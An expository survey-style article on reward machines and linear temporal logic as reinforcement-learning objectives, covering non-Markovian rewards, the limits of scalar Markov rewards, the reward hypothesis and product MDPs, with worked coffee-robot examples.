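# Reward machines and temporal logic as objectives for deep reinforcement learning

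## Rewards, histories and automata: the background

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which an agent learns by trial and error from a numerical reward. Each time the agent acts, the environment changes and the agent receives a reward. Over many attempts, the agent comes to favour the actions that earn more reward. Somebody has to write the rule that produces these rewards, even for a robot in the real world, as Toro Icarte, Klassen and colleagues (2018) observe in *Using Reward Machines for High-Level Task Specification and Decomposition in Reinforcement Learning*.

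Reward machines and temporal logic are two tools for specifying rewards that depend on more than the agent's latest move. A reward machine is a finite-state machine that tracks what has happened so far and sets the reward accordingly. Temporal logic is a formal language for statements about time, such as "always avoid the obstacles and eventually reach the door". Software can translate such a statement into a state machine, then use that machine to define a reward.

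### Learning from reward

Researchers usually model the environment as a Markov decision process, or MDP, with a set of states, a set of actions, and transition probabilities p(s′ | s, a), which give the chance of reaching state s′ after taking action a in state s. "Markov" means that these probabilities depend only on the current state and action. *Reward Machines* (Toro Icarte, Klassen and colleagues, 2020) uses a running example of an office laid out as a grid. The agent moves in the four cardinal directions, picks up coffee or mail on certain squares, delivers them on another, and breaks the decorations if it steps on them.

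A policy is a rule that gives the agent's action, or a distribution over actions, in each situation. To compare two policies one has to boil a whole trajectory down to a single number, and the standard choice is the discounted return:

G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + γ³r₃ + …

Here rₖ is the reward k steps from now and γ, the discount factor, usually lies between 0 and 1. With γ = 0.9, a reward of 1 adds about 0.35 to the return if it arrives ten steps from now and about 0.005 if it arrives fifty steps from now. The agent's task is to find a policy that maximizes the expected return.

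Most of the algorithms in this field work through the Q-function. Q(s, a) is the expected return of taking action a in state s and following a given policy afterwards. For an optimal policy it satisfies the Bellman equation:

Q(s, a) = Σ p(s′ | s, a) · [ r(s, a, s′) + γ · max Q(s′, a′) ]

The sum runs over the possible next states s′ and the maximum over the next actions a′. The value of an action is its immediate reward plus the discounted value of the best action in the next state, averaged over the possible next states according to their probabilities. An agent with the correct Q-function can pick the action with the highest value.

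The agent does not know the transition probabilities, so it has to estimate Q from experience. Q-learning, the classic method, keeps a table with one entry for each state-action pair. After every step, it moves the relevant entry a fraction of the way towards r + γ · max Q(s′, a′). If the agent tries every action in every state infinitely often and the step sizes are suitable, the table converges and yields an optimal policy.

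### When a neural network replaces the table

A table can't hold an entry for every camera image or every position of a robot arm, so deep reinforcement learning replaces the table with a neural network. In the best-known version, the deep Q-network (DQN), the network takes in a state and outputs an estimate of Q for each action. It trains on random batches of stored experience, and a second copy of the network, which the algorithm updates only occasionally, supplies the targets. DQN made large problems workable, but Toro Icarte and colleagues note that it loses the guarantee of convergence to an optimal policy.

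The reason is that adjusting a network's weights for one state also shifts its estimates for others, possibly including the state that supplies the target, whereas tabular Q-learning changes one entry at a time. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) recounts Baird's standard counterexample from 1995, a six-state environment in which Q-learning with a linear approximation makes the weights grow without bound. This instability comes from combining function approximation, learning from data that a different policy generated, and bootstrapping, which means updating estimates from other estimates. Any two of these are safe without the third.

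DQN contains all three and still learned to play many Atari games, which *Deep Reinforcement Learning and the Deadly Triad* (2018) calls perhaps surprising. According to *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026), Zhang and colleagues gave conditions in 2023 under which DQN's estimates converge, with an error that shrinks in proportion to 1/√N for a buffer of N stored experiences. One notable condition is that the network can represent the true Q-function, which practitioners can rarely check. *Non-Asymptotic Convergence of Stochastic Iterative Algorithms* (2026) still says that the behaviour of Q-learning with function approximation is not fully understood. A theorem about the tabular case is therefore weak evidence about any particular trained network.

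### Rewards that depend on history

A scalar Markov reward is a single number per step that depends only on the state the agent left, the action it took and the state it reached. Many ordinary goals do not fit this form. *Reinforcement Learning with Non-Markovian Rewards* (Gaon and Brafman, 2020) gives the example of a robot that should be rewarded for bringing coffee only if somebody requested it earlier and has not yet been served. If the state records only current requests and deliveries, two deliveries can look identical but deserve different rewards. The paper also describes a reward for serving food only if the person's hands were clean, which requires that the person washed them earlier and has not dirtied them since.

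An agent that treats such a reward as Markov will learn the wrong behaviour, and more training does not help. Suppose a robot receives a reward of 1 for making a coffee that someone ordered and a penalty of c for making any coffee, and an order is outstanding on a fraction p of the occasions when it could make one. The robot cannot tell whether there is an order, so its expected reward for making coffee is p − c every time, and it learns to make coffee always (if p is larger than c) or never. Gaon and Brafman warn of both outcomes.

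Adding the missing fact to the state can make the reward Markov again. In the coffee example, one extra bit recording whether an order is outstanding is enough. Outside pathological cases, such an addition always exists, but finding it is harder. A general history-dependent reward assigns a number to every finite sequence of states and actions. There are infinitely many such sequences, so a designer can't list them all and needs a finite description of which histories count.

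### Propositions, automata and regular languages

The description starts from propositions, which are named true-or-false facts about the environment, such as "the agent has coffee". After each step, a labelling function, in practice a program or a detector, determines which propositions hold. This turns the trajectory into a sequence of labels that a finite automaton can read one step at a time.

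A finite automaton has a finite set of states, an initial state, a rule that gives the next state for each current state and input, and a set of accepting states. Three states are enough for the coffee robot. Let r stand for a step in which somebody requests coffee, d for a step in which the agent delivers one, and n for a step with neither. (Assume that a request and a delivery never fall on the same step.)

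| Current state | after r | after d | after n |
|---|---|---|---|
| u₀: no order outstanding | u₁ | u₀ | u₀ |
| u₁: order outstanding | u₁ | u₂ | u₁ |
| u₂: order just served | u₁ | u₀ | u₀ |

The automaton starts in u₀, its only accepting state is u₂, and the robot earns 1 each time the automaton enters u₂. The sequence r, n, d ends in u₂. A second d immediately after leads to u₀ and earns nothing, because nobody ordered another cup. A d at the beginning leaves the automaton in u₀.

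An automaton's language is the set of sequences that leave it in an accepting state. The regular languages are those that some finite automaton recognises, or equivalently those that regular expressions describe. For the coffee robot, the expression is `(r|d|n)* r (r|n)* d`, which matches any sequence of steps, then a request, then any number of steps without a delivery, then a delivery. If the agent observes the automaton's state alongside the environment's, the reward depends only on the latest transition of the combined system, called the product MDP, and Q-learning applies as before.

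The table also shows a limit of regular languages. Two requests in a row lead to the same state as one, so the robot earns a single reward for two orders. Adding states would fix this for a backlog of up to, say, five orders, but no finite number of states can count a backlog that may grow without bound. Toro Icarte and colleagues give unbounded counting as their example of what a reward machine cannot express. *Actor-Predictor Architecture for Reinforcement Learning with Formal Specification Objectives* (2026) reports an agent that learned a pattern beyond this limit, the textbook non-regular example of some number of a's followed by equally many b's.

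### Linear temporal logic

Drawing automata by hand becomes tedious, and large ones are hard to read. Linear temporal logic (LTL) lets the designer write a formula instead, using the same propositions, the usual "and", "or" and "not", and operators for time. *On the (In)Tractability of Reinforcement Learning for LTL Objectives* (Yang, Littman and Carbin, 2021) illustrates the main time operators with three classic control exercises, which appear first below. The last two examples return to the coffee.

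- **G, "always".** A cart must balance a pole: G up, the pole always stays up.
- **F, "eventually".** A car must get up a hill: F goal, the car reaches the goal at some point.
- **F G, "eventually always".** A pendulum must swing up and stay there: F G up. It may fall any finite number of times first.
- **X, "next".** X delivery means that a delivery happens at the very next step.
- **U, "until".** (not delivery) U request means that no coffee arrives until somebody has asked for one, and that somebody does ask.

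The order of the operators matters. A pendulum that spins past the top forever satisfies G F up ("always eventually up") but not F G up ("eventually always up").

An LTL formula is either true or false of an infinite sequence. Chance in the environment and in the policy makes the trajectory random, so the agent aims to maximise the probability that its trajectory satisfies the formula, called the satisfaction probability. This objective differs from discounted return. Under F goal, a car that arrives after five steps does no better than one that arrives after five thousand, and a car that has driven for a million steps without arriving has not violated the formula, because it might still arrive. A variant, LTLf, applies the same operators to finite sequences and corresponds to ordinary finite automata. For infinite sequences, the corresponding automaton is a Büchi automaton, which accepts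 a sequence if it passes through an accepting state infinitely often.

A formula requires only what it literally states. G (request → F delivery), "every request eventually leads to a delivery", roughly describes the coffee task, but it sets no deadline and allows a robot to deliver unlimited coffee that nobody ordered. The three-state automaton gives no reward for those extra cups. A designer who objects to them has to add a clause to the formula.

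### From program verification to reward machines

That formula has almost the same shape as one in Pnueli's *The Temporal Logic of Programs* (1977). Pnueli wanted to prove properties of software that never halts, such as an operating system, and his work did not involve learning. The classical notion of correctness covered only programs that compute a result and stop. Pnueli reduced correctness to two ideas. Invariance means that a property holds throughout the run, for instance that two processes never enter their critical sections together. Eventuality means that one situation always leads to another later on, and his example was an operating system that grants every request. He took the operators F and G from philosophers' tense logic and showed that a procedure can decide whether an eventuality holds in a system with finitely many states.

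In planning research, Bacchus, Boutilier and Grove (1996) argued in *Rewarding Behaviors* that people often want to reward behaviour that extends over time, but that it is difficult to design a state space that records just enough history to do so. They attached values to formulas of a temporal logic and gave an algorithm that builds an equivalent MDP automatically. Their logic describes the past, with operators such as "previously", "once" and "since", so the agent can tell at each step whether a formula is true. For example, a formula can reward the agent for achieving a goal within k steps of a request. The algorithm listed every state explicitly, so the computation it needed grew exponentially with the number of variables in the problem. A year later, Bacchus, Boutilier and Grove (1997), in *Structured Solution Methods for Non-Markovian Decision Processes*, avoided listing the states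 by adding a few temporal variables to a compact description of the problem. Both methods were for planners, which know the transition probabilities in advance.

Toro Icarte and colleagues introduced reward machines in 2018, bringing the idea to agents that have to learn those probabilities or do without them. They assumed, reasonably, that the agent does not know how the world works, but saw less reason to hide the reward function from it, since a person wrote that function. A reward machine outputs rewards as it moves from state to state, and the agent can inspect it. For example, an agent that sees a two-stage machine for coffee delivery can exploit the task's two-stage structure.

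### What a specification is for

Alur, Bansal and colleagues (2021), in *A Framework for Transforming Specifications in Reinforcement Learning*, list the advantages of logical specifications for designers. Requirements on overall behaviour are more natural to state in logic than as rewards on single transitions. The learning algorithm has the specification in advance and can exploit its structure. Someone else can also check the trained policy against the formula without referring to the reward used in training. This last advantage matters most where the consequences of failure are serious. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024) bases an approach to AI safety on such checking, combining a mathematical description of acceptable effects with a model of the world and a verifier.

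Alur and colleagues describe the usual way to train an agent from a formula in four steps: translate the formula into an automaton, combine the automaton with the environment, put rewards on the transitions of the resulting product, and run a standard learning algorithm. Problems can arise at different steps, and it helps to consider them separately.

The designer may not be able to state the objective at all. A finite automaton cannot track the unbounded coffee backlog, and some objectives do not concern single trajectories.

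Alur and colleagues call a translation from one objective to another optimality-preserving if every policy that is optimal for the new objective is also optimal for the old one, whatever the transition probabilities. The last condition is strict because those probabilities are unknown when the reward is written. With discounting, a reward that looks sensible can fail to preserve optimality. Suppose the formula is F delivery, with a reward of 1 on delivery and γ = 0.9. A short route takes two steps but wrecks the robot 5 per cent of the time, while a long one takes ten steps and never fails. The expected return is about 0.77 for the short route and 0.35 for the long one, so the agent takes the short route, although the long one satisfies the formula with certainty.

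Even a reward that perfectly preserves the specified objective determines only which policies are optimal. Testing or verification is needed to check whether a neural network has found one of them after finite training.

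## Objectives that a scalar Markov reward cannot express

A scalar Markov reward can express almost every task under one definition of "task", but it cannot express several familiar kinds of task under a stricter definition.

### Two senses of expressing a task

In the weaker sense, a task is a single policy, and a reward expresses it if that policy is optimal. Such a reward always exists if the policy is deterministic and stationary, meaning that it depends only on the current state. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards*, construct one by giving a reward of 0 for the action that the policy takes in each state and −1 for every other action. The same construction works for a set of policies if the set can be described by listing the acceptable actions in each state. It fails for "always go in the same direction" on a grid because every direction is acceptable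 in every square, so a policy that keeps turning is also optimal. No Markov reward can make playing rock, paper and scissors with equal probability the only optimal policy.

In the stronger sense, a task is an ordering of all policies from worse to better, and a reward expresses it if the expected return ranks the policies in the same order. Skalse and Abate prefer this sense because training in a complex environment seldom reaches the optimum, and the reward influences which suboptimal policy the designer ends up with.

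The recipe above can produce a reward that favours a harmful suboptimal policy over a harmless one. In the coffee robot example with γ = 0.9, a policy that begins with five harmless wrong turns loses about 4.1 in discounted return, while a policy that takes a single wrong step, onto a decoration that it breaks, loses at most 1.

The stronger sense is demanding, however, because a reward fails it by misranking even two terrible policies that no training run would produce. A proof that no reward expresses an ordering therefore shows that training might go wrong short of the optimum, but not that it will.

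### A task with two states and no reward

*On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (Abel, Dabney and colleagues, 2021) defines a task in three ways, as a set of acceptable policies, a partial ordering of policies, or a partial ordering of trajectories of a fixed length. In the first case, the acceptable policies must all be optimal and every other policy must be worse. The paper motivates the orderings with a small grid that contains a goal and a fire. "Reach the goal as fast as possible" specifies the best behaviour but does not rank standing still against walking into the fire, and most designers would want to distinguish between the two.

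For each definition, they proved that some task in some environment has no Markov reward. Their main counterexample has two states and two actions, and the agent must choose each action in exactly one of the states. To make this concrete, imagine a robot that passes through room A and then room B, and should switch on the heater in exactly one of them. Write a₁ and a₀ for the rewards for switching on the heater in room A and for leaving it off, and b₁ and b₀ for the same in room B. The four possible trajectories have these returns:

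| Heaters on | Acceptable? | Return |
|---|---|---|
| A only | yes | a₁ + γb₀ |
| B only | yes | a₀ + γb₁ |
| both | no | a₁ + γb₁ |
| neither | no | a₀ + γb₀ |

A Markov reward assigns the same value to switching on heater B whether or not heater A is already on. The two acceptable returns therefore have the same sum as the two unacceptable ones, so the acceptable returns cannot both be higher than both unacceptable ones. Changing γ does not help.

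Another of their counterexamples is less troubling. In it, the reward would have to separate two policies that differ only in a state the agent never reaches, and few designers would need to make that distinction.

The 2021 theorem establishes only that some finite environments contain a set of policies that a scalar Markov reward cannot express. *The syntax and semantics of goals* (Abel and Ho, 2026) informally restates the result as if every finite environment contained such a set. That is too strong, because in an environment with a single state, any set of deterministic policies can be expressed by giving reward 0 to the actions those policies choose and −1 to all others.

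### Finding a reward or proving that there is none

For a known environment, a computer can settle the question. The expected return of a policy π is a weighted sum of the rewards:

J(π) = Σ ρ(s, a) · R(s, a)

ρ(s, a) is the expected number of times that the policy takes action a in state s, with later visits discounted. If the transition probabilities are known, these counts are fixed and only the rewards are unknown. The requirement that policy 1 be better than policy 2 is then a linear inequality in the rewards. Abel and colleagues combine these inequalities into a linear program that looks for the reward separating good from bad policies by the largest margin. If that margin is above zero, the reward is suitable; otherwise, no suitable reward exists.

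The number of bad policies can be exponential in the number of states, but the algorithm runs in polynomial time because it considers only those that differ from an acceptable policy in a single state. Any other bad policy can be improved one state at a time until it is optimal, and one of the policies along the way must be one of these neighbours. If the acceptable policies have higher value than the neighbours, they therefore also have higher value than all the other bad policies.

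The algorithm needs the transition probabilities, which a reinforcement learning agent usually lacks. A reward that it finds for one environment may also fail in another. Abel and colleagues prove that a task can have a suitable reward in each of several environments but no single reward that works in all of them.

They also measured how often random tasks can be expressed by a Markov reward. They used tiny environments, mostly with four states and three actions, and drew 200 random sets of acceptable policies for each setting. In nearly all settings, no reward could express some of the sets. The expressible share was higher when the acceptable policies only had to score higher than the rest than when they also had to score equally, and it fell as the acceptable policies became less alike. So the failures are not limited to contrived examples. But random sets of policies are a poor model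 of what designers want, so these shares are weak evidence of how often real tasks fail.

In a second experiment, the algorithm constructed a reward for the grid with the fire, where the agent slips sideways 35 per cent of the time. Under the two acceptable policies, the agent always moved in a safe direction when next to the fire and relied on slips to make progress. Q-learning quickly found one of these policies with the constructed reward. With the usual reward of +1 for the goal and −1 for the fire, it learned policies that differed slightly from both, on average over 50 runs.

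### Several objectives at once

Skalse and Abate take the stronger sense of expressing a task and ask which kinds of ordering have a reward. Their first theorem concerns an agent with several rewards R₁, …, Rₖ, whose expected returns are J₁, …, Jₖ, and a rule that ranks policies by those returns. If any single Markov reward reproduces the ranking, then a weighted sum does:

R(s, a) = w₁R₁(s, a) + … + wₖRₖ(s, a)

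The proof uses the fact that each Jᵢ and the expected return J of the single reward are linear functions of the visit counts. Two policies with identical values of J₁, …, Jₖ must tie in the ranking, so they must also have the same J. A linear function that stays constant whenever k other linear functions do is a weighted sum of those functions. Part of the proof extends this from the visit counts that policies can produce to the whole space around them. Skalse and Abate compare the result with Harsanyi's theorem of 1955, which derives a group's welfare as a weighted sum of individual utilities.

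Many sensible rules are not weighted sums. The table lists four of them for two rewards, along with the degenerate cases in which a single reward is enough.

| Rule | Which policy ranks higher | When one reward is enough |
|---|---|---|
| Lexicographic | the one with higher J₁; J₂ only breaks ties | J₁ or J₂ is the same for all policies, or they rank policies identically or in exact reverse |
| Max-min | the one whose lower return is higher | one of the returns is never above the other |
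| Threshold | the one that reaches more of the set thresholds | all policies reach the same thresholds |
| Constrained | among policies with J₁ at least c, the one with higher J₂ | all policies meet the constraint, none does, or J₁ and J₂ rank policies identically |

The max-min rule scores a robot that serves two offices by how many coffees the worse-served office gets. One policy brings ten coffees to the first office and none to the second, another does the reverse, and a third brings five to each. Their max-min scores are 0, 0 and 5. If each coffee is instead rewarded with w₁ at the first office and w₂ at the second, the policies' returns are 10w₁, 10w₂ and 5w₁ + 5w₂. The third return is the average of the other two, so no weights can rank the third policy above both.

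Lexicographic rules matter for safety, where a designer may want no gain in speed to justify any increase in risk. Putting a large weight on safety can still allow such a trade. Suppose the reward for speed is at most 10 and the probability of avoiding an accident has a weight of 1,000. A policy that raises the accident risk by half a percentage point loses 5 in the safety term but may gain 10 from speed. A larger weight reduces the added risk that the agent will accept but does not eliminate it.

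In a single known, finite environment, a large enough weight makes the lexicographically best policy optimal, because there are only finitely many deterministic policies. This expresses the task only in the weaker sense, since the remaining policies are still ordered wrongly, and the weight has to suit the environment. Shakerinava, Ravanbakhsh and Oberman (2025) also grant in *Beyond Scalar Rewards* that a scalar may be enough when the environment is known and fixed.

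### Aversion to risk

Many people would prefer a policy that reliably earns 5 to one that earns 11 with probability 0.5 and otherwise nothing. An agent that maximises expected return prefers the gamble, because its expected return is 5.5. Economists model this preference for the sure option with a concave utility function, in which each additional unit adds less utility than the one before. If utility is the square root of the return, the sure option has an expected utility of about 2.24 and the gamble about 1.66.

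A designer might hope to build the same caution into the reward, by finding a second reward whose return G₂ is a concave function of the original return G₁. Skalse and Abate's second theorem rules this out. If γ is at least 0.5 and two Markov rewards rank all trajectories in the same order, then

G₁ = b · G₂ + a, with b > 0

Such an affine transformation changes the unit and the zero point but not the attitude to risk. A scalar Markov reward therefore cannot express the exponential, logarithmic, quadratic or power utilities that economists commonly use.

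If a trajectory consists only of two transitions, x and y, in some order, its return is a weighted average of the returns of "always x" and "always y", with weights that depend on when x occurs. If γ is at least 0.5, every possible weighting corresponds to some order, much as every number between 0 and 1 has a binary expansion. For every pair of transitions, these trajectories therefore fill the line between the two extremes. Two linear functions that have the same ties along all of these lines must be affine transformations of each other.

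Skalse and Abate leave open whether the condition on γ is necessary, but a small example shows that γ needs some lower limit. Suppose γ = 0.1 and three transitions have rewards of 0, 0.4 and 1. The first step at which two trajectories differ then determines which has the higher return. The same is true if the middle reward is 0.6, so the two reward functions rank all trajectories identically without being affine transformations of each other. This matters little in practice, where γ is typically 0.9 or more.

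A more important qualification is that the theorem covers every conceivable sequence of states and actions, including those that a given environment never produces. A designer who knows that the robot will face only this gamble can cut the 11 to 9, which makes the gamble worth only 4.5. In a tree-shaped environment, where only one path leads to each state, the designer can assign any value to the end of each path. Skalse and Abate answer that this requires detailed knowledge of the environment and that the reward would produce different behaviour in other environments.

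### What remains possible

"You should always be able to return to the start" requires that the agent be able to go back, whether or not it ever does. Skalse and Abate call such tasks modal, a term from philosophy for what is possible or necessary, and describe them with a reward that depends on the transition probabilities as well as on the state and action. For example, the agent might receive a reward of -1 whenever it enters a state from which it cannot return to the start.

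Their third theorem shows that, in any given environment, some ordinary reward orders policies the same way as the modal reward. But no single ordinary reward does so in every environment, unless the modal reward doesn't actually depend on the transition probabilities. For example, an office door might lock behind the robot in one building and open from both sides in another. Going through the door should be penalized in the first building but not in the second, even though the state and action are the same.

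The proof is short, because the second half follows almost directly from the definitions. The practical argument is more important. To write the reward for a given building, the designer has to list every state from which the start cannot be reached. Skalse and Abate consider this contrary to the purpose of reinforcement learning, which is to let agents cope with unknown environments. Their objection concerns the work and knowledge required, so it is weaker for a team with a good simulator, which can compute the list automatically.

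Even such a team might want a modal task, because simulators are imperfect. An agent that learns to avoid unsafe states in simulation may still pass close to them, and a small error in the simulator could then cause an accident in the real world. A modal task can require the agent to avoid states from which it could quickly reach an unsafe one, which leaves a margin for such errors.

These tasks can still be learnable even though no scalar Markov reward expresses them. Researchers have built specialised algorithms for lexicographic, constrained and risk-sensitive objectives. For modal tasks, Skalse and Abate sketch, but do not implement, an agent that learns a second Q-function for returning to the start and uses that function's current estimate to set the reward for the main task.

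### The reward hypothesis

Richard Sutton stated the opposing view in 2004 as the reward hypothesis: we can think of all goals and purposes as the maximisation of expected cumulative reward. Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2023), in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, neither confirm nor refute it. They work out what a goal has to be like for the hypothesis to hold. For them, a goal is a set of preferences between lotteries, where a lottery assigns probabilities to finite histories of observations and actions. They impose five axioms:

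- Completeness: for any two lotteries, the designer prefers one or is indifferent.
- Transitivity: preferences do not run in circles.
- Independence: if A is better than B, then a coin toss between A and C is better than the same coin toss between B and C.
- Continuity: if A is better than B and B is better than C, some mixture of A and C is exactly as good as B.
- Temporal γ-indifference: adding the same transition to the front of two histories multiplies the strength of the preference between them by a discount factor, which may depend on the transition.

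The first four axioms are von Neumann and Morgenstern's axioms of expected utility. They guarantee a reward equal to the change in utility from each new transition, but this reward may depend on the entire history. Bowling and colleagues prove that a Markov reward, with a discount factor that may vary between transitions, can reproduce the preferences if and only if all five axioms hold.

Each inexpressible task violates at least one of the theorem's axioms. The heater task violates only the fifth, since the value of switching on heater B depends on what came before. Lexicographic goals violate continuity, because no mixture of a fast run and an accident is exactly as good as a slow, safe run. Constrained goals violate independence as well. Suppose a robot should deliver as much coffee as possible while using at most 10 units of energy on average. Plan A delivers 1 cup for 10 units, plan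 B delivers 5 cups for 11 units, and plan C delivers nothing for 9 units. A is better than B because B exceeds the budget. But mixing each plan with C reverses the preference, since a fair coin toss between B and C delivers 2.5 cups for 10 units on average, while one between A and C delivers only 0.5 cups.

Defenders of the hypothesis can reply that such preferences are incoherent, since a coin toss should not reverse a comparison. That reply seems to dismiss them too readily, because an average energy budget is an ordinary engineering requirement, and an engineer who learned that it violates independence would have little reason to give it up. A Markov reward is enough when the axioms hold, but this does not show that every reasonable goal satisfies them.

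Later work mostly accepts the theorem but disputes how widely it applies. Abel, Ho and Harutyunyan (2024), in *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning*, call the reward hypothesis a dogma of the field and recommend a nuanced approach to it. *Illuminating the Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning under Evolutionary Light* (2025) treats the hypothesis as settled on its own terms but argues that it was not designed to capture the kind of goal-directed process that evolution is. Abel and Ho's comparison of ways to state goals ranks risk-sensitive, constrained and lexicographic goals as more expressive than Markov reward.

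Shakerinava and colleagues show that without continuity, the reward becomes a list of numbers, which the agent compares in order of priority (lexicographically). If the designer regards one outcome as infinitely bad, two numbers are enough, one for the probability of avoiding that outcome and one for ordinary reward. Much of the usual theory still holds, including the existence of a deterministic, stationary policy that is optimal from every starting state. Constrained problems lack this property, and their best policy may have to choose some actions at random. Shakerinava and colleagues caution that lexicographic goals suit only cases where no trade-off is acceptable, which may be uncommon, and they offer no new learning algorithm.

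Even when all five axioms hold, designers still have to find the reward. *Optimizing Return Distributions with Distributional Dynamic Programming* (Ávila Pires, Rowland and colleagues, 2025) cites Knox and colleagues' review of published reward functions for autonomous driving. Under the most risk-averse of these functions, a policy would be acceptable even if it crashed 2,000 times as often as the reviewers estimate that drunk 16- and 17-year-old drivers do in the United States.

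### Whether a richer state removes the problem

Adding one bit to the state to record whether heater A is on solves the heater task, just as an extra bit solved the coffee task. Reward machines add such bits systematically. A richer state can repair violations of the fifth axiom but not violations of independence or continuity, because the expected return of a lottery over trajectories is the probability-weighted average of their returns, however much of the past the state contains.

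Risk-sensitive objectives benefit most from adding memory to the state. Ávila Pires and colleagues add a running total of past reward, which they call the stock. If rewards are not discounted and tasks end after a bounded number of steps, the designer can choose a utility function f and reward the agent with f(new total) − f(old total) at every step. The intermediate terms cancel, so the agent maximises the expected utility of its final total, which corrects the choice between 5 and 11. The approach also works with neural networks. A variant of DQN that received the stock as an input learned to produce a range of requested scores in the Atari game Pong.

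Discounting narrows the choice of utility function f, which must then satisfy f(γc) = αf(c) + (1 − α)f(0) for some constant α and every total c. The exponential utility does not satisfy this condition when γ is below 1.

Some measures of risk, such as conditional value-at-risk (the average return over the worst outcomes, say the worst 5 per cent), are not expected utilities, and Ávila Pires and colleagues prove that no reward on the augmented state is equivalent to them. Their method can still find a policy that is optimal for conditional value-at-risk if the initial stock is chosen suitably, so this task can be expressed in the weaker sense but not the stronger one.

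The same distinction complicates an example from Bowling and colleagues, in which an agent maximises its mean return minus a penalty for variance. They attribute the difficulty to the fifth axiom and recommend a richer state, which does recover the best policy in their example. As a ranking, however, the objective also violates independence. With a penalty of 3 times the variance, a sure 1 scores 1 and a sure 0 scores 0, but a coin toss between 1 and 0 scores 0.5 − 0.75 = −0.25, which is worse than the 0 scored by a coin toss between 0 and 0.

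For several objectives, whether a scalar Markov reward is enough depends on whether the rule applies to averages or to individual runs. Suppose the coffee robot tosses a coin each morning to choose which office to serve that day. Both offices receive five cups a day on average, so the policy has the best max-min score, but under any reward its value is the average of the values of serving only the first office and serving only the second. Adding memory to the state does not change this. If the designer instead wants both offices to get coffee every day, it is enough to add two counters to the state and give a reward each evening equal to the smaller count.

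Constraints divide in the same way. An energy limit on every run only requires the state to track the energy used so far. *Learning Infinite-Horizon Average-Reward CMDPs via State Augmentation* (2026) describes an earlier method of this type, by Sootla and colleagues, in which the reward becomes minus infinity once the agent violates the constraint. The 2026 paper replaces the infinite penalty with a bounded one, which makes it possible to limit both the lost reward and the total violation. This helps an agent learn a good policy for a constrained problem, but it does not turn an average constraint into an equivalent scalar reward.

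Memory helps least with modal tasks, such as always being able to return to the start. A robot's record of every door it has passed through does not show which of them open from the other side. A state variable for whether the start is still reachable would solve the problem, but computing it requires knowledge of the building, which someone must already have or the robot must gain by trying the doors.

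## Reward machines step by step

Several of the repairs above gave the agent a little extra memory, such as a bit for heater A or a counter for each office. A reward machine is a standard way to write down that memory together with the rewards that depend on it.

### The definition

Toro Icarte and colleagues define a reward machine for a given set of propositions, environment states and actions. It has five parts:

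- U is a finite set of machine states.
- u₀ is the member of U in which the machine starts.
- F is a finite set of terminal states, none of them in U. The episode ends when the machine reaches one. F can be empty, for tasks that never end.
- δᵤ is the transition function. It takes the current machine state and the set of propositions that hold after the latest step, and returns the next machine state.
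- δᵣ is the state-reward function. It takes the current machine state and returns a reward function r(s, a, s′).

At each step, a reward machine returns a reward function, and the agent's reward is the value of that function for the state it left, the action it took and the state it reached. A simple reward machine returns a number instead of a function, and that number depends only on the machine state and which propositions are true.

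Simple machines cover most published examples, but not all. Toro Icarte and colleagues trained a simulated robot with six joints to run back and forth between two points. Their machine gives a reward of 1,000 for each lap and subtracts a small penalty on every step that grows with the square of the forces the robot applies. No finite list of propositions can record those forces exactly, so this task needs the full definition. Conversely, any simple machine can be turned into a full one by having it return a reward function that applies the labelling function.

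A simple reward machine attaches each reward to a transition, which can reduce the number of states needed. The three-state automaton for the coffee robot shrinks to two states, "no order outstanding" and "order outstanding". A request moves the machine from the first to the second, and a delivery moves it back with a reward of 1.

### Coffee without broken decorations

In the standard example, an agent in the office grid must bring coffee to the office without stepping on a decoration. The environment's state is only the agent's position, and "coffee" means the agent is at the coffee station, so the machine has to record whether the agent has been there.

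| Machine state | Propositions that hold | Next state | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| u₀: no coffee yet | decoration | end | 0 |
| u₀ | coffee, no decoration | u₁ | 0 |
| u₀ | anything else | u₀ | 0 |
| u₁: carrying coffee | decoration | end | 0 |
| u₁ | office, no decoration | end | 1 |
| u₁ | anything else | u₁ | 0 |

This example runs the reward machine on three squares in a row, with the coffee station to the west, a hallway in the middle and the office to the east. There is a decoration on the square north of the hallway. The agent starts in the hallway, has not yet learned the task, and goes to the office first.

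| Step | Move | Propositions | Machine state | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | hallway, east, office | office | u₀ → u₀ | 0 |
| 2 | office, west, hallway | none | u₀ → u₀ | 0 |
| 3 | hallway, west, coffee station | coffee | u₀ → u₁ | 0 |
| 4 | coffee station, east, hallway | none | u₁ → u₁ | 0 |
| 5 | hallway, east, office | office | u₁ → end | 1 |

In steps 1 and 5, the agent takes the same action from the same square and reaches the same next square, but it earns 0 in step 1 and 1 in step 5, so no reward function that depends only on (s, a, s′) can produce both rewards.

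In another episode the agent fetches the coffee straight away and then takes a wrong turn.

| Step | Move | Propositions | Machine state | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | hallway, west, coffee station | coffee | u₀ → u₁ | 0 |
| 2 | coffee station, east, hallway | none | u₁ → u₁ | 0 |
| 3 | hallway, north, decoration | decoration | u₁ → end | 0 |

The return is 0, the same as for an agent that never moves, so an agent that breaks a decoration loses only the chance of a delivery. *Lecture 2*, a set of teaching slides by Alechina and Logan, uses a harsher machine for the related task of fetching both coffee and mail, in which stepping on a decoration earns minus infinity. But if the agent sometimes slips and every route to the coffee passes a decoration, then every policy that fetches the coffee has an expected return of minus infinity, and standing still is better than any of them. A finite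 penalty lies between these two extremes, and the designer has to choose its size.

### Why the reward becomes Markov

The product MDP treats the pair (s, u) as a single state, where s is the environment's state and u is the machine's. Suppose the agent takes action a in (s, u) and the environment moves to s′. The labelling function maps s, a and s′ to the set of true propositions, and the transition function maps u and those propositions to the next machine state u′. The reward depends only on u, s, a and s′, not on anything that happened before the agent reached (s, u), so it is Markov in the product MDP.

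The transition probabilities also pass the same test. The probability of reaching (s′, u′) is p(s′ | s, a) if u′ is the machine state just computed, and zero otherwise. In the first episode above, step 1 starts from (hallway, u₀) and step 5 starts from (hallway, u₁). These are different transitions in the product, so they can have different rewards.

The construction also leaves the task unchanged. Because the machine is deterministic, the environment's trajectory determines the machine's, and a policy earns the same return in the product as in the original environment with the machine running alongside. A finite product with discounted reward always has an optimal policy that depends only on the current pair of environment and machine states, so the agent never needs to remember more of the past than the machine state. This assumes that the agent can see the machine state and that the labelling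 function makes no mistakes. A later section drops these assumptions.

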